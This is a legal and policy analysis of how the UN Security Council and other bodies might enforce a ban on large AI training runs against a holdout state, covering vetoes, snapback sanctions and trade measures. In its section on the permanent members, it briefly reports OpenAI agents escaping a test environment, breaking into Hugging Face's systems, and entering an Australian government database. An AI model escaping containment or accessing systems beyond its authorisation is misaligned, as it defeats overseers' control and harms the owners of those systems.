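In September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council began to make a different kind of rule. Its *Resolution 1373* (2001) declared that any act of international terrorism threatens international peace and security. Under Chapter VII, it required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. It named no country and set no end date, and it gave governments 90 days to report on their progress.

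Smit Duijzentkunst (2008), in *Interpretation of legislative Security Council resolutions*, calls such resolutions legislative because the duties they impose are general, abstract and unlimited in place and time. One such resolution took some of its content from a 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, reports that the treaty had only four parties when the Council acted and 188 by 2023, and attributes the increase to the resolution. A coalition whose new treaty had few members would want a similar increase.

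The other leading example is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which requires all states to deny support to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass laws that stop such actors from making or acquiring them. States must also guard sensitive materials and control exports, transit and financing.

Resolution 1540 does not ban weapons held by states. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", and it leaves the rights and duties of parties to the three main weapons treaties unchanged. Pakistan, which had a nuclear arsenal, voted for the resolution and told the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) that it would continue to develop its arsenal and would never allow inspections.

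If the Council copied this model for AI, every government would have to stop terrorists and unlicensed companies from training dangerous models, but could still train them itself. The hypothetical holdout runs its own data centre, so the rule would not apply to its project. A private developer would also be exempt if the government gave it a licence. The export controls would be more useful because they would require every country to have a system for checking where AI chips go, but they would not forbid an exporter from selling chips to the holdout's government.

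### The argument over legislation

Opponents of Council legislation argue that the Charter gives it police powers over particular crises, and that general law should come from treaties. They can point to Article 26, under which the Council formulates plans for regulating armaments and submits them to members, and to Article 13, which gives the General Assembly the task of encouraging the development of international law. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, an Italian jurist, thought the Council could override states' rights where enforcing peace required it, but could not make law. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice had made a similar point in his dissent in the Namibia case, writing that the Council existed "to keep the peace, not to change the world order".

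Stefan Talmon, a German international lawyer, defends the practice. Musmeci reports Talmon's argument that the Council can deal with abstract threats as well as specific ones, provided its measures are genuinely linked to maintaining peace. The Charter's text supports this view, because Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the Council to name a country. Article 41 also does not limit the Council's measures to one country.

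Governments had the same argument before the Council adopted Resolution 1540. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak at the Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), an open debate six days before the vote. The Philippines insisted that "those who are bound should be heard". Algeria said the Charter does not let the Council legislate, but accepted the resolution as an exceptional response to an urgent danger. Singapore would have preferred a treaty, but thought terrorists might strike during the years needed to negotiate one. Supporters of an AI ban could make a stronger version of Singapore's argument, since the holdout needs only 14.5 days.

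India objected most strongly. The day before the vote, its ambassador complained in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (Nambiar, 2004) that the Council was assuming legislative and treaty-making powers that the Charter did not envisage. India would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified, or rules from any source that went against its constitution or national interests. It had supported the aim of keeping these weapons from terrorists and had proposed General Assembly resolutions on the subject. During the debate, it warned that export controls often deny technology to responsible countries with legitimate needs. Many developing countries would probably make the same complaint about an embargo on AI chips.

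The objection about unsigned treaties has a good legal answer, which is that a Council resolution repeating a treaty's terms gets its force from the Charter, and India has ratified the Charter. Resolution 1718 required North Korea to follow the NPT's rules from 2006 on, whether or not its withdrawal from the NPT was valid. India's broader claim, that it may refuse any rule contrary to its national interests, is hard to reconcile with Article 25. The political objection is stronger. Pakistan complained that the Council could not fairly oversee disarmament when five of its members kept nuclear weapons and could veto any action against themselves.

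Later practice has strengthened the Council's position, at least on terrorism. In 2014 Resolution 2178 ordered states to punish people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, which no treaty then required. More than 100 states sponsored it, according to Musmeci, and India praised the new legal framework. Further resolutions in 2017 and 2019, each with more than 60 sponsors, required states to collect air passengers' data and tightened the rules on terrorist finance. Musmeci shares the critics' view of the Council's original powers, but argues that this acceptance now helps to show what Article 41 means, since under the law of treaties the parties' later practice can guide a treaty's interpretation.

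Resolution 1540 has also lasted. The Council set up the resolution's committee for no more than two years but has extended the committee's mandate until 30 November 2032, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes.

States that accept Council rules on terrorism may not accept them on AI. Musmeci finds that states are less willing to support general legislation on other subjects, and suggests that one reason they support rules on terrorism is that governments can use vague definitions of it against domestic opponents. Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, argues that changes in world politics have made it impossible for the Council's legislative role to grow, and that the Council has largely stopped legislating because of the reaction to Resolution 1540. Wang still regards the existing resolutions as binding.

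*Legislator of Last Resort*, a symposium paper on weapons proliferation, argues that the Council's legitimacy is more secure when it enforces existing law than when it makes new law. It still makes a case for legislating on proliferation, because the field is narrow and closely tied to peace, and because a general rule treats states as formal equals. The equality argument would help an AI resolution only if the United States, China and the other permanent members accepted the same limits on training as everyone else.

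An order to the holdout alone would be legally safer for the coalition than a worldwide prohibition. A general ban on AI training by states would go further than Resolution 1540, whose sponsors had to assure other governments that it would not impose new disarmament duties on states. The coalition could combine an order to the holdout with general rules on private developers and chip exports, for which there is more precedent. The coalition would, however, need a new order for each later holdout.

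### Limits on the Council and who can enforce them

The Council's power is wide but has limits. Article 24(2) requires it to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, and most lawyers think it must also respect peremptory norms. It could not, for example, order states to torture the holdout's engineers. Ordering a halt to a training run or an embargo on chips would be well within those limits.

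The ICJ has no general power to review whether the Security Council has exceeded its authority. It can consider whether a Council decision is valid when a case or a request for an advisory opinion requires this, as it did over Namibia, but it starts by presuming that UN bodies have acted within their powers. The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion on a resolution about AI, but a holdout state could not do so alone.

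The fullest judicial examination of the Council's powers came from a tribunal that the Council had created. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to set up the tribunal trying him. In 1995 the tribunal's appeals chamber held that it could examine this argument in order to settle its own jurisdiction. It found that the Council has wide discretion to identify a threat to the peace but must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles, and that Article 41 allowed the Council to create the tribunal.

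Opponents of Council legislation can also use the Tadić decision. *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter* (2011) quotes the chamber's remark that the UN system has no "legislature, in the technical sense of the term". The paper argues that legal means cannot stop the growth of UN powers, because there are no enforceable criteria and no compulsory way to settle disputes. It proposes that the Council leave to states whatever they can do equally well themselves. For AI, that might mean the Council sets a common limit on training but lets each government decide how to license developers.

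Courts can interfere with how states carry out a resolution. The European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he was on the Council's list of people associated with al-Qaida. A lower EU court held in 2005 that it could test the Council's decisions only against peremptory norms, and Kadi lost. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, because he had not had a proper chance to answer the evidence. The Court stressed that it was reviewing EU law and not the Council's resolution, so member states still had their duties under the Charter. The Council later created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, and it removed Kadi in 2012.

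The holdout's government could not rely on *Kadi* to escape an order to stop training. But a chip dealer or AI researcher whose assets the Council had frozen might win a challenge to the freeze in a European court. A resolution that targets individuals should therefore give reasons for each listing and provide an independent way to challenge it.

States can also disobey together. In June 1998 African governments announced that they would stop observing the Council's sanctions on Libya unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial of the Lockerbie suspects in a neutral country. Within three months the two governments had agreed to a trial in the Netherlands. No court had ruled the sanctions unlawful, but the threat probably helped change British and American policy. A chip embargo that most governments thought unfair could meet the same resistance.

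### Can training an AI threaten the peace?

The Council has interpreted "threat to the peace" to cover much more than military and border conflicts. In September 2014, when Ebola had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa, the Council found in Resolution 2177 that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak threatened international peace and security, even though the outbreak involved no hostile intent and no aggression by the affected countries' governments. The coalition could argue by analogy that an AI system might endanger other countries even if its developers meant no harm.

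The Ebola analogy has weaknesses. The outbreak was visible and already deadly, and the affected countries had asked for help. The resolution called on governments to send aid and lift travel restrictions, but it did not invoke Chapter VII or order anyone to stop anything. In July 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about half a million people, the Council used weaker wording, finding only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace and security. Musmeci links those words to Chapter VI of the Charter, which is mainly about settling disputes peacefully.

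Weapons offer a better precedent for acting before anyone is hurt. Resolution 1540 treats the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat in itself. Chatham House explains that the resolution followed a 1992 Council declaration, and that finding a threat allowed the Council to set binding rules. But every government knows what a nuclear weapon does, while experts still disagree about whether a large general-purpose model could escape human control.

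The Council has done little to develop the law on this point. The NYU Center on International Cooperation found in 2026 that the implications of AI for Article 39 "remain underdeveloped", and recommended that the Council clarify them. The Center focused mainly on AI in warfare, cyberattacks and disinformation, so practice is even less settled on the danger of training a model at all. It also found that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated AI body. The Council's informal meeting on AI on 2 September 2026 dealt with practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts.

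Council members disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* described diverging views on the Council's role in addressing AI-related threats. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the careful wording of a Council statement on AI to divisions over whether the Council should help govern the technology at all.

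Legally, the Council could probably still find that the holdout's project threatened the peace. The Charter leaves that judgement to the Council's members, and the Tadić decision suggests that a court would be reluctant to overrule them. The finding would be more persuasive if the holdout's own tests had revealed dangerous behaviour or if it had refused to let anyone examine the system, but less so if permanent members were still training larger models.

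The coalition could avoid the scientific dispute by pointing to how other states might react. A large training run outside the ban could lead rivals to resume their own work, or a frightened neighbour to attack the data centre. Those are ordinary threats to the peace, and governments could recognise them without agreeing on whether AI could cause extinction. But if the most likely attackers were coalition members, the holdout could fairly object that the coalition was asking the Council to restrain it because the coalition's own members might bomb it. Article XII of the draft agreement contemplates strikes on non-parties.

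### What the resolution would have to contain

Lawyers often disagree about whether a resolution is binding. In March 2024 the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza during Ramadan. The United States called the resolution non-binding, and South Korea noted that it did not contain the word "decide" or invoke Chapter VII, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen considered it binding, as Wang records. Among the lawyers Responsible Statecraft consulted, Eran Sthoeger thought the missing terms made the resolution non-binding, but Aslı Bâli disagreed, relying on the ICJ's broader reading of the Charter in the Namibia case.

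The International Court of Justice held in that case that whether a resolution binds states depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes and any other relevant circumstances. It found a duty even in a paragraph that "calls upon" states to avoid certain dealings with South Africa. Pakistan read Resolution 1540 more narrowly in 2004, insisting that only the paragraphs beginning with "decides" created binding duties. A coalition facing a hostile government should therefore use "decides" for every obligation, so that the duty doesn't depend on a court's interpretation.

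| Clause the resolution needs | What it does | Fault to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| "Determines" that the holdout's project is a threat to international peace and security | Meets the condition in Article 39 | Expressing only "concern", or finding that the project is "likely to endanger" peace |
| "Acting under Chapter VII" and taking measures under Article 41 | Answers the objection that the data centre is a domestic matter, and shows that the Council is not authorising force | Citing no Charter provision, which invites a dispute like the one over Gaza |
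| "Decides" that the holdout shall stop any training run above 10^24 FLOP | Creates the main duty | "Urges" or "calls upon", or putting the demand in the preamble |
| Applies the limit to the government, everyone on its territory and runs that they conduct abroad | Closes the obvious ways around the order | Copying Resolution 1540's definition, which exempts people acting under a state's authority |
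| "Decides" that the holdout shall declare its chips, keep its training records and admit inspectors within 24 hours | Lets others check compliance | Merely inviting the holdout to cooperate |
| "Decides" that all states shall stop supplying it with AI chips and remote computing | Binds suppliers and gives the embargo priority over trade treaties | Encouraging states to restrict supplies, which leaves their trade duties in place |
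| Sets up a monitoring committee and conditions for ending the measures | Tells the holdout how to comply and keeps the order under review | Leaving the end of the order to the coalition's discretion |

The limit needs a definition of a training run, or the holdout could split its work into ten smaller runs and claim that none exceeded the limit. The Security Council could save time by referring to the draft agreement's definitions, as it referred to the NPT in Resolution 1718. It should not automatically adopt later changes to them, because the draft agreement's Executive Council could then change the duties of a UN member that had never accepted its authority. The Security Council could instead set the limit itself and have its own committee propose changes.

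If a private company does the training, the resolution also has to make clear whom it binds. The ICJ advised in its 2010 Kosovo opinion that this depends on each resolution's wording and circumstances, as Social Europe's *Gaza* explains. The simplest solution is to order the government to stop the company, because Article 25 directly binds only states.

All of this requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council can act quickly if its members agree. It responded to North Korea's first nuclear test in five days, but even that would be too slow to stop the holdout's run at the ceiling. An order that took as long as Resolution 1373 would come two and a half days after the run had finished. Resolution 1540 took about seven months of diplomacy, from President George W. Bush's request to the General Assembly until the vote.

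The coalition would therefore have to agree on a text before training began, preferably when the state started buying chips. The Council could then order the state to accept inspection before switching on the cluster, and stop further deliveries.

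## The veto and the ways around it

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block an order to the holdout by voting against it. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, every non-procedural decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

Read literally, this requires all five to vote in favour, but the Council has long allowed resolutions to pass when a permanent member abstains. In the Namibia case, South Africa challenged a resolution on which Britain and the Soviet Union had abstained, and the International Court of Justice held that UN members had generally accepted the practice. Absence does not block a decision either. In 1950 the Council recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings, and no permanent member has repeated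 that mistake.

A permanent member that dislikes an order can therefore abstain and let it pass, although each such abstention means the coalition needs one more vote from the ten elected members. If all five permanent members vote in favour, the coalition needs four elected members. If three vote in favour and two abstain, it needs six. Seven states can defeat a resolution without any veto by abstaining or voting against it.

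Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no member can veto them. In December 2014 the Council put human rights in North Korea on its agenda even though China and Russia voted against it. A coalition with nine votes could in the same way force a public meeting about the holdout's data centre, but it could not order the holdout to do anything.

### Where the permanent members stand on AI

The United States is the most likely of the five permanent members to veto a general limit on AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council on 24 September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and called fixation on existential risk a danger to progress (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*; Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). He repeated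 the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

The Council returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, at a meeting France convened. Stanciuc reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) that this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over five days.

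Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, came closest to asking for a ban. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he urged governments to agree that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to release.

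The company heads asked for less. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and said companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted more open-source AI and warned against letting fear drive decisions.

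Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI (Hendrix, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, 2026).

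China supports global governance of AI but has not called for a ban. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the September meeting against "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive blocs that force countries to take sides, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). The draft agreement's presumption against chip sales to non-parties is hard to reconcile with either position.

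Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, told the same meeting that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on its own controls. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), he also believed that international talks must be intergovernmental and based on consensus. France and Britain were the most favourable. The French foreign minister compared AI to atomic energy and asked for common rules within the UN, while his British counterpart wanted a single set of global safety standards. France also argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

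These incidents support the coalition's argument that AI can threaten international peace. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database, so the harm had already crossed a border. But the developer was American, and a resolution that relied on this evidence would give other states reason to ask why the Council was restraining a smaller country instead.

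At an open debate on 24 November, Fu defended every country's right to use technology peacefully and opposed "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xinhua's fuller account, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), adds that he wanted AI always to remain under human control. He also said that the more urgent a situation is, the more room governments should leave for diplomacy. A coalition asking China to approve an order within days could expect the same argument.

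Guterres told the debate that the Council has a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace, Xinhua reported. About 100 countries had just tried and failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Such a treaty would be narrower than a ban on superintelligence. Council members had set up an informal group of experts on technology, which first met on 18 November. No permanent member appears to have proposed a binding limit on AI training by early December.

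### Four versions of the holdout

The hypothetical state with 20,000 chips has a chance of escaping a Council order that depends largely on who its friends and enemies are, which the example has not yet specified.

A holdout that is a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any order against it. On 25 February 2022, the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the attack that eleven members supported. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the judgment that Nicaragua had won against it in the International Court of Justice. Under MIRI's plan the United States and China would found the ban, so the only permanent members that could hold out would be Russia, Britain and France. If smaller countries founded it instead, the holdouts would probably include the United States and China, which train the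 largest models, and the Council could not act against either.

A close ally of a permanent member is almost as safe from Security Council measures as the member itself, unless its patron chooses not to veto them. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension for the investigators who had blamed Syria's government for chemical attacks. China was more willing to restrain North Korea. It voted for sanctions in 2006 after negotiators limited them to non-military measures under Article 41, and it accepted tougher ones through 2017. But in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed another round. A coalition seeking an abstention on AI could likewise propose a resolution limited to international inspection and a temporary halt to training, with an explicit statement that nobody may use force.

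A holdout is much more exposed if no permanent member will use its veto to protect it. In March 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya by ten votes to none, with Russia and China among the five members that abstained. Both later complained that NATO had used the resolution to overthrow Libya's government, and they have been warier of such wording since.

A permanent member might veto an AI order even against a state with no allies, because it dislikes the precedent. The United States, for example, might worry that other governments would later cite a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP against American companies. Negotiators faced a similar worry in 2008, when the Council let foreign navies pursue pirates into Somalia's territorial waters. They added wording that the resolution applied only to Somalia and did not establish customary international law. Similar wording could help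 an AI order pass, but the coalition would give up a useful piece of evidence for a customary ban.

The coalition's prospects are best if the United States and China both oppose the holdout. They could write the resolution together, and would then need seven more votes and no veto from the other three permanent members. France and Britain have not used the veto since 1989, which leaves Russia as the main risk. After North Korea's sixth nuclear test in September 2017, American and Chinese diplomats negotiated new sanctions, and the Council adopted them unanimously eight days after the test. In eight days, the holdout's cluster would complete about 5.5 x 10^24 FLOP, more than half of its planned run.

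Cooperation of this kind on AI has barely begun. Hendrix reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI and to open a channel for discussing serious security incidents. The channel could help the two governments establish what a holdout was doing, but it does not commit either to vote for anything.

### When a party to a dispute must abstain

Article 27(3) itself restricts the veto. In decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes under Chapter VI, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". Britain did not vote in April 1947 when the Council recommended that it and Albania take the Corfu Channel dispute to the International Court of Justice.

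The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting does not cover sanctions under Chapter VII, so a holdout with a permanent seat could still veto them. The rule does apply under Chapter VI, but there the Council mainly investigates disputes and recommends ways to settle them. The holdout could also avoid abstaining by arguing that the Council was considering a general "situation" rather than a dispute between particular states. An ally with its own permanent seat would not be a party to the dispute, so it could still use its veto.

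Since 1960, Security Council members have rarely applied the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting. When Russia vetoed the Ukraine resolution in 2022, Norway argued that Russia should have abstained under this rule, but the veto stood.

The rule could also deprive the coalition of votes. If the United States and China demanded that Russia stop a training run, all three would arguably be parties to the dispute and have to abstain, so the coalition would need nine votes from the remaining twelve members. Other coalition members on the Council might have to abstain too. The rule would be most useful for obtaining an investigation that a permanent member wanted to block, if enough uninvolved states supported it.

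### Taking the case to the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Under its Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly will consider the matter immediately and may recommend collective measures. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so Russia could not veto the session on Ukraine that opened on 28 February 2022.

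The General Assembly can act quickly. It voted 141 to 5 to condemn the invasion of Ukraine on 2 March 2022, five days after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on it. The Assembly could probably hold an emergency session on the holdout state and vote before the training run finished.

The Assembly can bind members on some internal matters, such as their share of the UN budget, but under Articles 10, 11 and 14 of the Charter it can only recommend how they should deal with a threat to peace. The holdout could therefore ignore a resolution urging it to stop without breaking any legal duty.

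The Assembly could also recommend that other states stop selling chips to the holdout. In May 1951, during the Korean War, it recommended an embargo on shipping arms, petroleum and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. Governments already free to stop chip sales could use a recommendation to coordinate. A government bound by a trade treaty to give the holdout access to its market would have a harder time, because a recommendation creates no Charter obligation that would override the treaty. Some lawyers argue that an Assembly recommendation can still justify otherwise unlawful measures, but relying on that argument is much less secure than relying on a Council decision.

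The resolution offers even less support for using force. It mentions recommending armed force for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not for a threat to the peace. The holdout has not attacked anyone, so its training run would at most be a threat.

A recommendation on an important question such as peace and security needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and the coalition could not be sure of getting that majority. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, but the speakers wanted different things. Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina's president opposed state control of AI altogether. Many developing countries might see a chip embargo as an attempt to keep them behind.

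Since April 2022, Resolution 76/262 has also required the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. The first such debate took place in June 2022, after China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. Both governments explained their vetoes publicly, but the sanctions remained blocked.

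The prospect of that debate may make abstaining more attractive to a government that cares about its reputation, but it is unlikely to change the mind of one that sees AI as essential to its security. Ten working days is usually two weeks, so if the holdout began training on the day of the veto, the debate might take place half a day before the training run ended.

### How the Iran snapback reversed the veto

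The Council can arrange in advance for a veto to favour enforcement. It did this in Resolution 2231 of July 2015, which endorsed a nuclear agreement that Iran had reached with the five permanent members and Germany.

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and imposed several rounds of sanctions. Iran said its programme was peaceful, much as a state rejecting an AI prohibition would. Under the 2015 agreement Iran accepted limits and inspections, and the Council ended the sanctions on condition that they could return, an arrangement that became known as the snapback.

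Ordinarily, a government that wanted to restore sanctions would need a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Under Resolution 2231, a participant in the agreement could instead notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

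The United States tried to use the snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement. It argued that it still had the right to do so because Resolution 2231 listed it by name as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed. The Council's president took no action, and most governments did not accept the American claim that sanctions had returned.

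Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the agreement, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, which was far above the agreed limit. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed negotiations, gave inspectors access and accounted for its most highly enriched uranium, but the two sides did not reach a deal.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria supported it. Nine members voted against, including the United States, Britain and France, and two abstained. A week later a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Neither resolution came near the nine votes needed to pass, so both would have failed even without a veto.

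Russia and China said that the notification was invalid. They argued that the European governments had broken their own commitments by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift, and had skipped steps in the agreement's procedure for settling disputes. They also blamed the crisis on the United States' withdrawal from the agreement in 2018. In their view, the old sanctions never returned, and Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 as planned.

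The European governments answered that Iran's breaches were plain, that they had started the dispute procedure in 2020, and that the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed there was significant non-performance. The wording favours them, because the resolution does not require the Council to confirm that belief or the accuser to prove its own good conduct. But no court has settled the dispute, and sanctions that Russia and China refuse to recognise put much less pressure on Iran.

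### A snapback clause for AI

Suppose that the Council imposes a chip embargo on the holdout, which then agrees to inspections in return for relief. The Council could suspend the embargo on terms such as these:

> The embargo is suspended while the State keeps every training run below 10^24 FLOP and admits inspectors. If the inspectors report that the State has exceeded this limit or refused them entry, the suspension ends 24 hours after the Council receives their report, unless the Council decides to continue the suspension.

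The clause differs from Resolution 2231 in ways that respond to the Iranian dispute and to the speed of AI training.

| Question | Resolution 2231 | A possible AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process? | Any participant in the nuclear agreement | Inspectors whom the Council has appointed |
| What must they allege? | "Significant non-performance" | A run above the limit, or refusal of entry |
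| How long does the Council have? | 30 days | 24 hours |
| What could the cluster compute in that time? | 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP | 7 x 10^23 FLOP |
| When does the power to restore sanctions expire? | After ten years | When the Council decides to end it |

If inspectors start the process, governments cannot argue about whether the accuser has left the agreement or broken its own promises, but they would argue about who the inspectors were. The holdout would have little trust in the Coalition Technical Body, which the United States and China lead. The UN's scientific panel on AI might help choose more acceptable experts, although its task is to assess evidence, not to inspect data centres.

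Quick automatic sanctions also make mistakes more harmful. If the inspectors wrongly reported a breach, the embargo would return, and any permanent member could veto a resolution to lift it again. The clause should therefore let the inspectors correct their report and suspend the embargo again themselves. It could also end a restored embargo after 90 days unless they confirmed the breach was continuing.

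A renewed embargo would stop the holdout from getting new chips and remote computing, but it would not disable the 20,000 chips it already owned. The snapback is therefore mainly a deterrent, and it would matter more to a state that still needed foreign equipment than to one that could finish its run with what it had.

The permanent members would first have to agree to the clause, because adopting it requires nine votes and no veto. Resolution 2231 passed unanimously after all five had helped negotiate the agreement with Iran, and all five had voted for the last major round of sanctions in 2010. The snapback preserved their earlier consensus on sanctions after relations between them had broken down, but it could not have created sanctions that one of them had always opposed.

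In principle, a general snapback could cover the permanent members too. If the United States, China and Russia all accepted limits on training under such a clause, none could later veto the return of sanctions against itself. Those governments would be least willing to accept this device because it is the only one here that could produce binding measures against a permanent member. A clause that covered only one smaller state would be easier to pass.

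### How a veto can end monitoring

Sanctions can remain in force after the Council loses its means of monitoring compliance. From 2009 a panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea, but its mandate had to be renewed every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April.

Russia said the sanctions were outdated and had asked for an expiry date on them. The panel had also been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, so Russia had an interest in ending the panel's work. The sanctions had no expiry date and stayed legally binding.

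A coalition drafting an AI resolution should therefore give the inspectors a mandate that continues until the Council votes to end it. A permanent member would then need nine votes to close the inspectorate and could not do so with a single veto. Russia might reject such a mandate at the start, and the coalition would then have to decide whether a temporary inspectorate was worth having.

The committee that supervises the inspectors must be designed with similar care. The Council's sanctions committees usually decide by consensus, so any of the fifteen members can block a decision, including an elected member that is friendly with the holdout. If the resolution let the committee update the training limit, one objection could keep an obsolete limit in place.

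In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries formed their own team to monitor the sanctions on North Korea. It can publish its findings, but it has no mandate from the Security Council, and states outside the group have no specific duty to cooperate with it.

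## Trade bans and secondary sanctions against non-members

If the Security Council is deadlocked, coalition members can still stop their own trade with the holdout and pressure companies in other countries that keep supplying it. International law gives governments wide freedom to restrict their own trade, but much less freedom to restrict business between foreigners abroad.

### Refusing to trade

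A state that has not promised to trade with another can refuse to sell it chips. This is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that a state may take at any time, as Franchini notes in *Extraterritorial sanctions in response to global security challenges* (2023). Coalition members could also end research exchanges with a non-member and refuse visas to its engineers.

Nicaragua's case against the United States shows how broad this freedom is. The United States stopped economic aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent in 1983 and banned nearly all trade with the country in May 1985. Nicaragua argued that these measures together amounted to unlawful intervention. The International Court of Justice found no breach of the customary rule against intervention.

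The Court did find that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation between the two countries. The United States had given notice to end the treaty, but the notice took a year to take effect and the embargo began within days. The treaty also allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The Court held that it could judge necessity itself, and it was not persuaded that the embargo was necessary, because the United States had been criticising the same Nicaraguan policies for four years without imposing one.

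A coalition member with a similar treaty should therefore give notice well before the holdout orders its chips. It should also expect a court to ask why a training run of 10^25 FLOP has become an emergency when the member's own companies have completed larger ones.

The Court's ruling on intervention does not cover every kind of economic pressure. Intervention is unlawful when one state coerces another on matters the other may decide freely, and Franchini thinks some economic sanctions probably meet that test because of their intensity and aims. A holdout that cannot buy AI chips is still free to choose its policies. It would have a stronger complaint if the coalition also cut off food and medicine until the holdout gave up AI. In 2018 the Court ordered the United States to lift sanctions that blocked humanitarian goods and aircraft safety parts from reaching Iran. That order rested on a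 treaty, but a coalition would be wise to exempt the same goods.

### When a treaty duty stands in the way

If a trade treaty obliges a coalition member to sell to the holdout, the member could suspend that duty as a countermeasure, but only in response to an earlier breach by the holdout. The classic example is from 1978, when France stopped Pan American from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from California to Paris. The United States thought this broke their aviation agreement and ordered Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles. The two governments agreed on arbitration before the order took effect, and the arbitrators held that the American response was permissible and not clearly disproportionate.

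After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the water in their shared stretch of the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken the dam treaty, but that the diversion was out of proportion to the breach.

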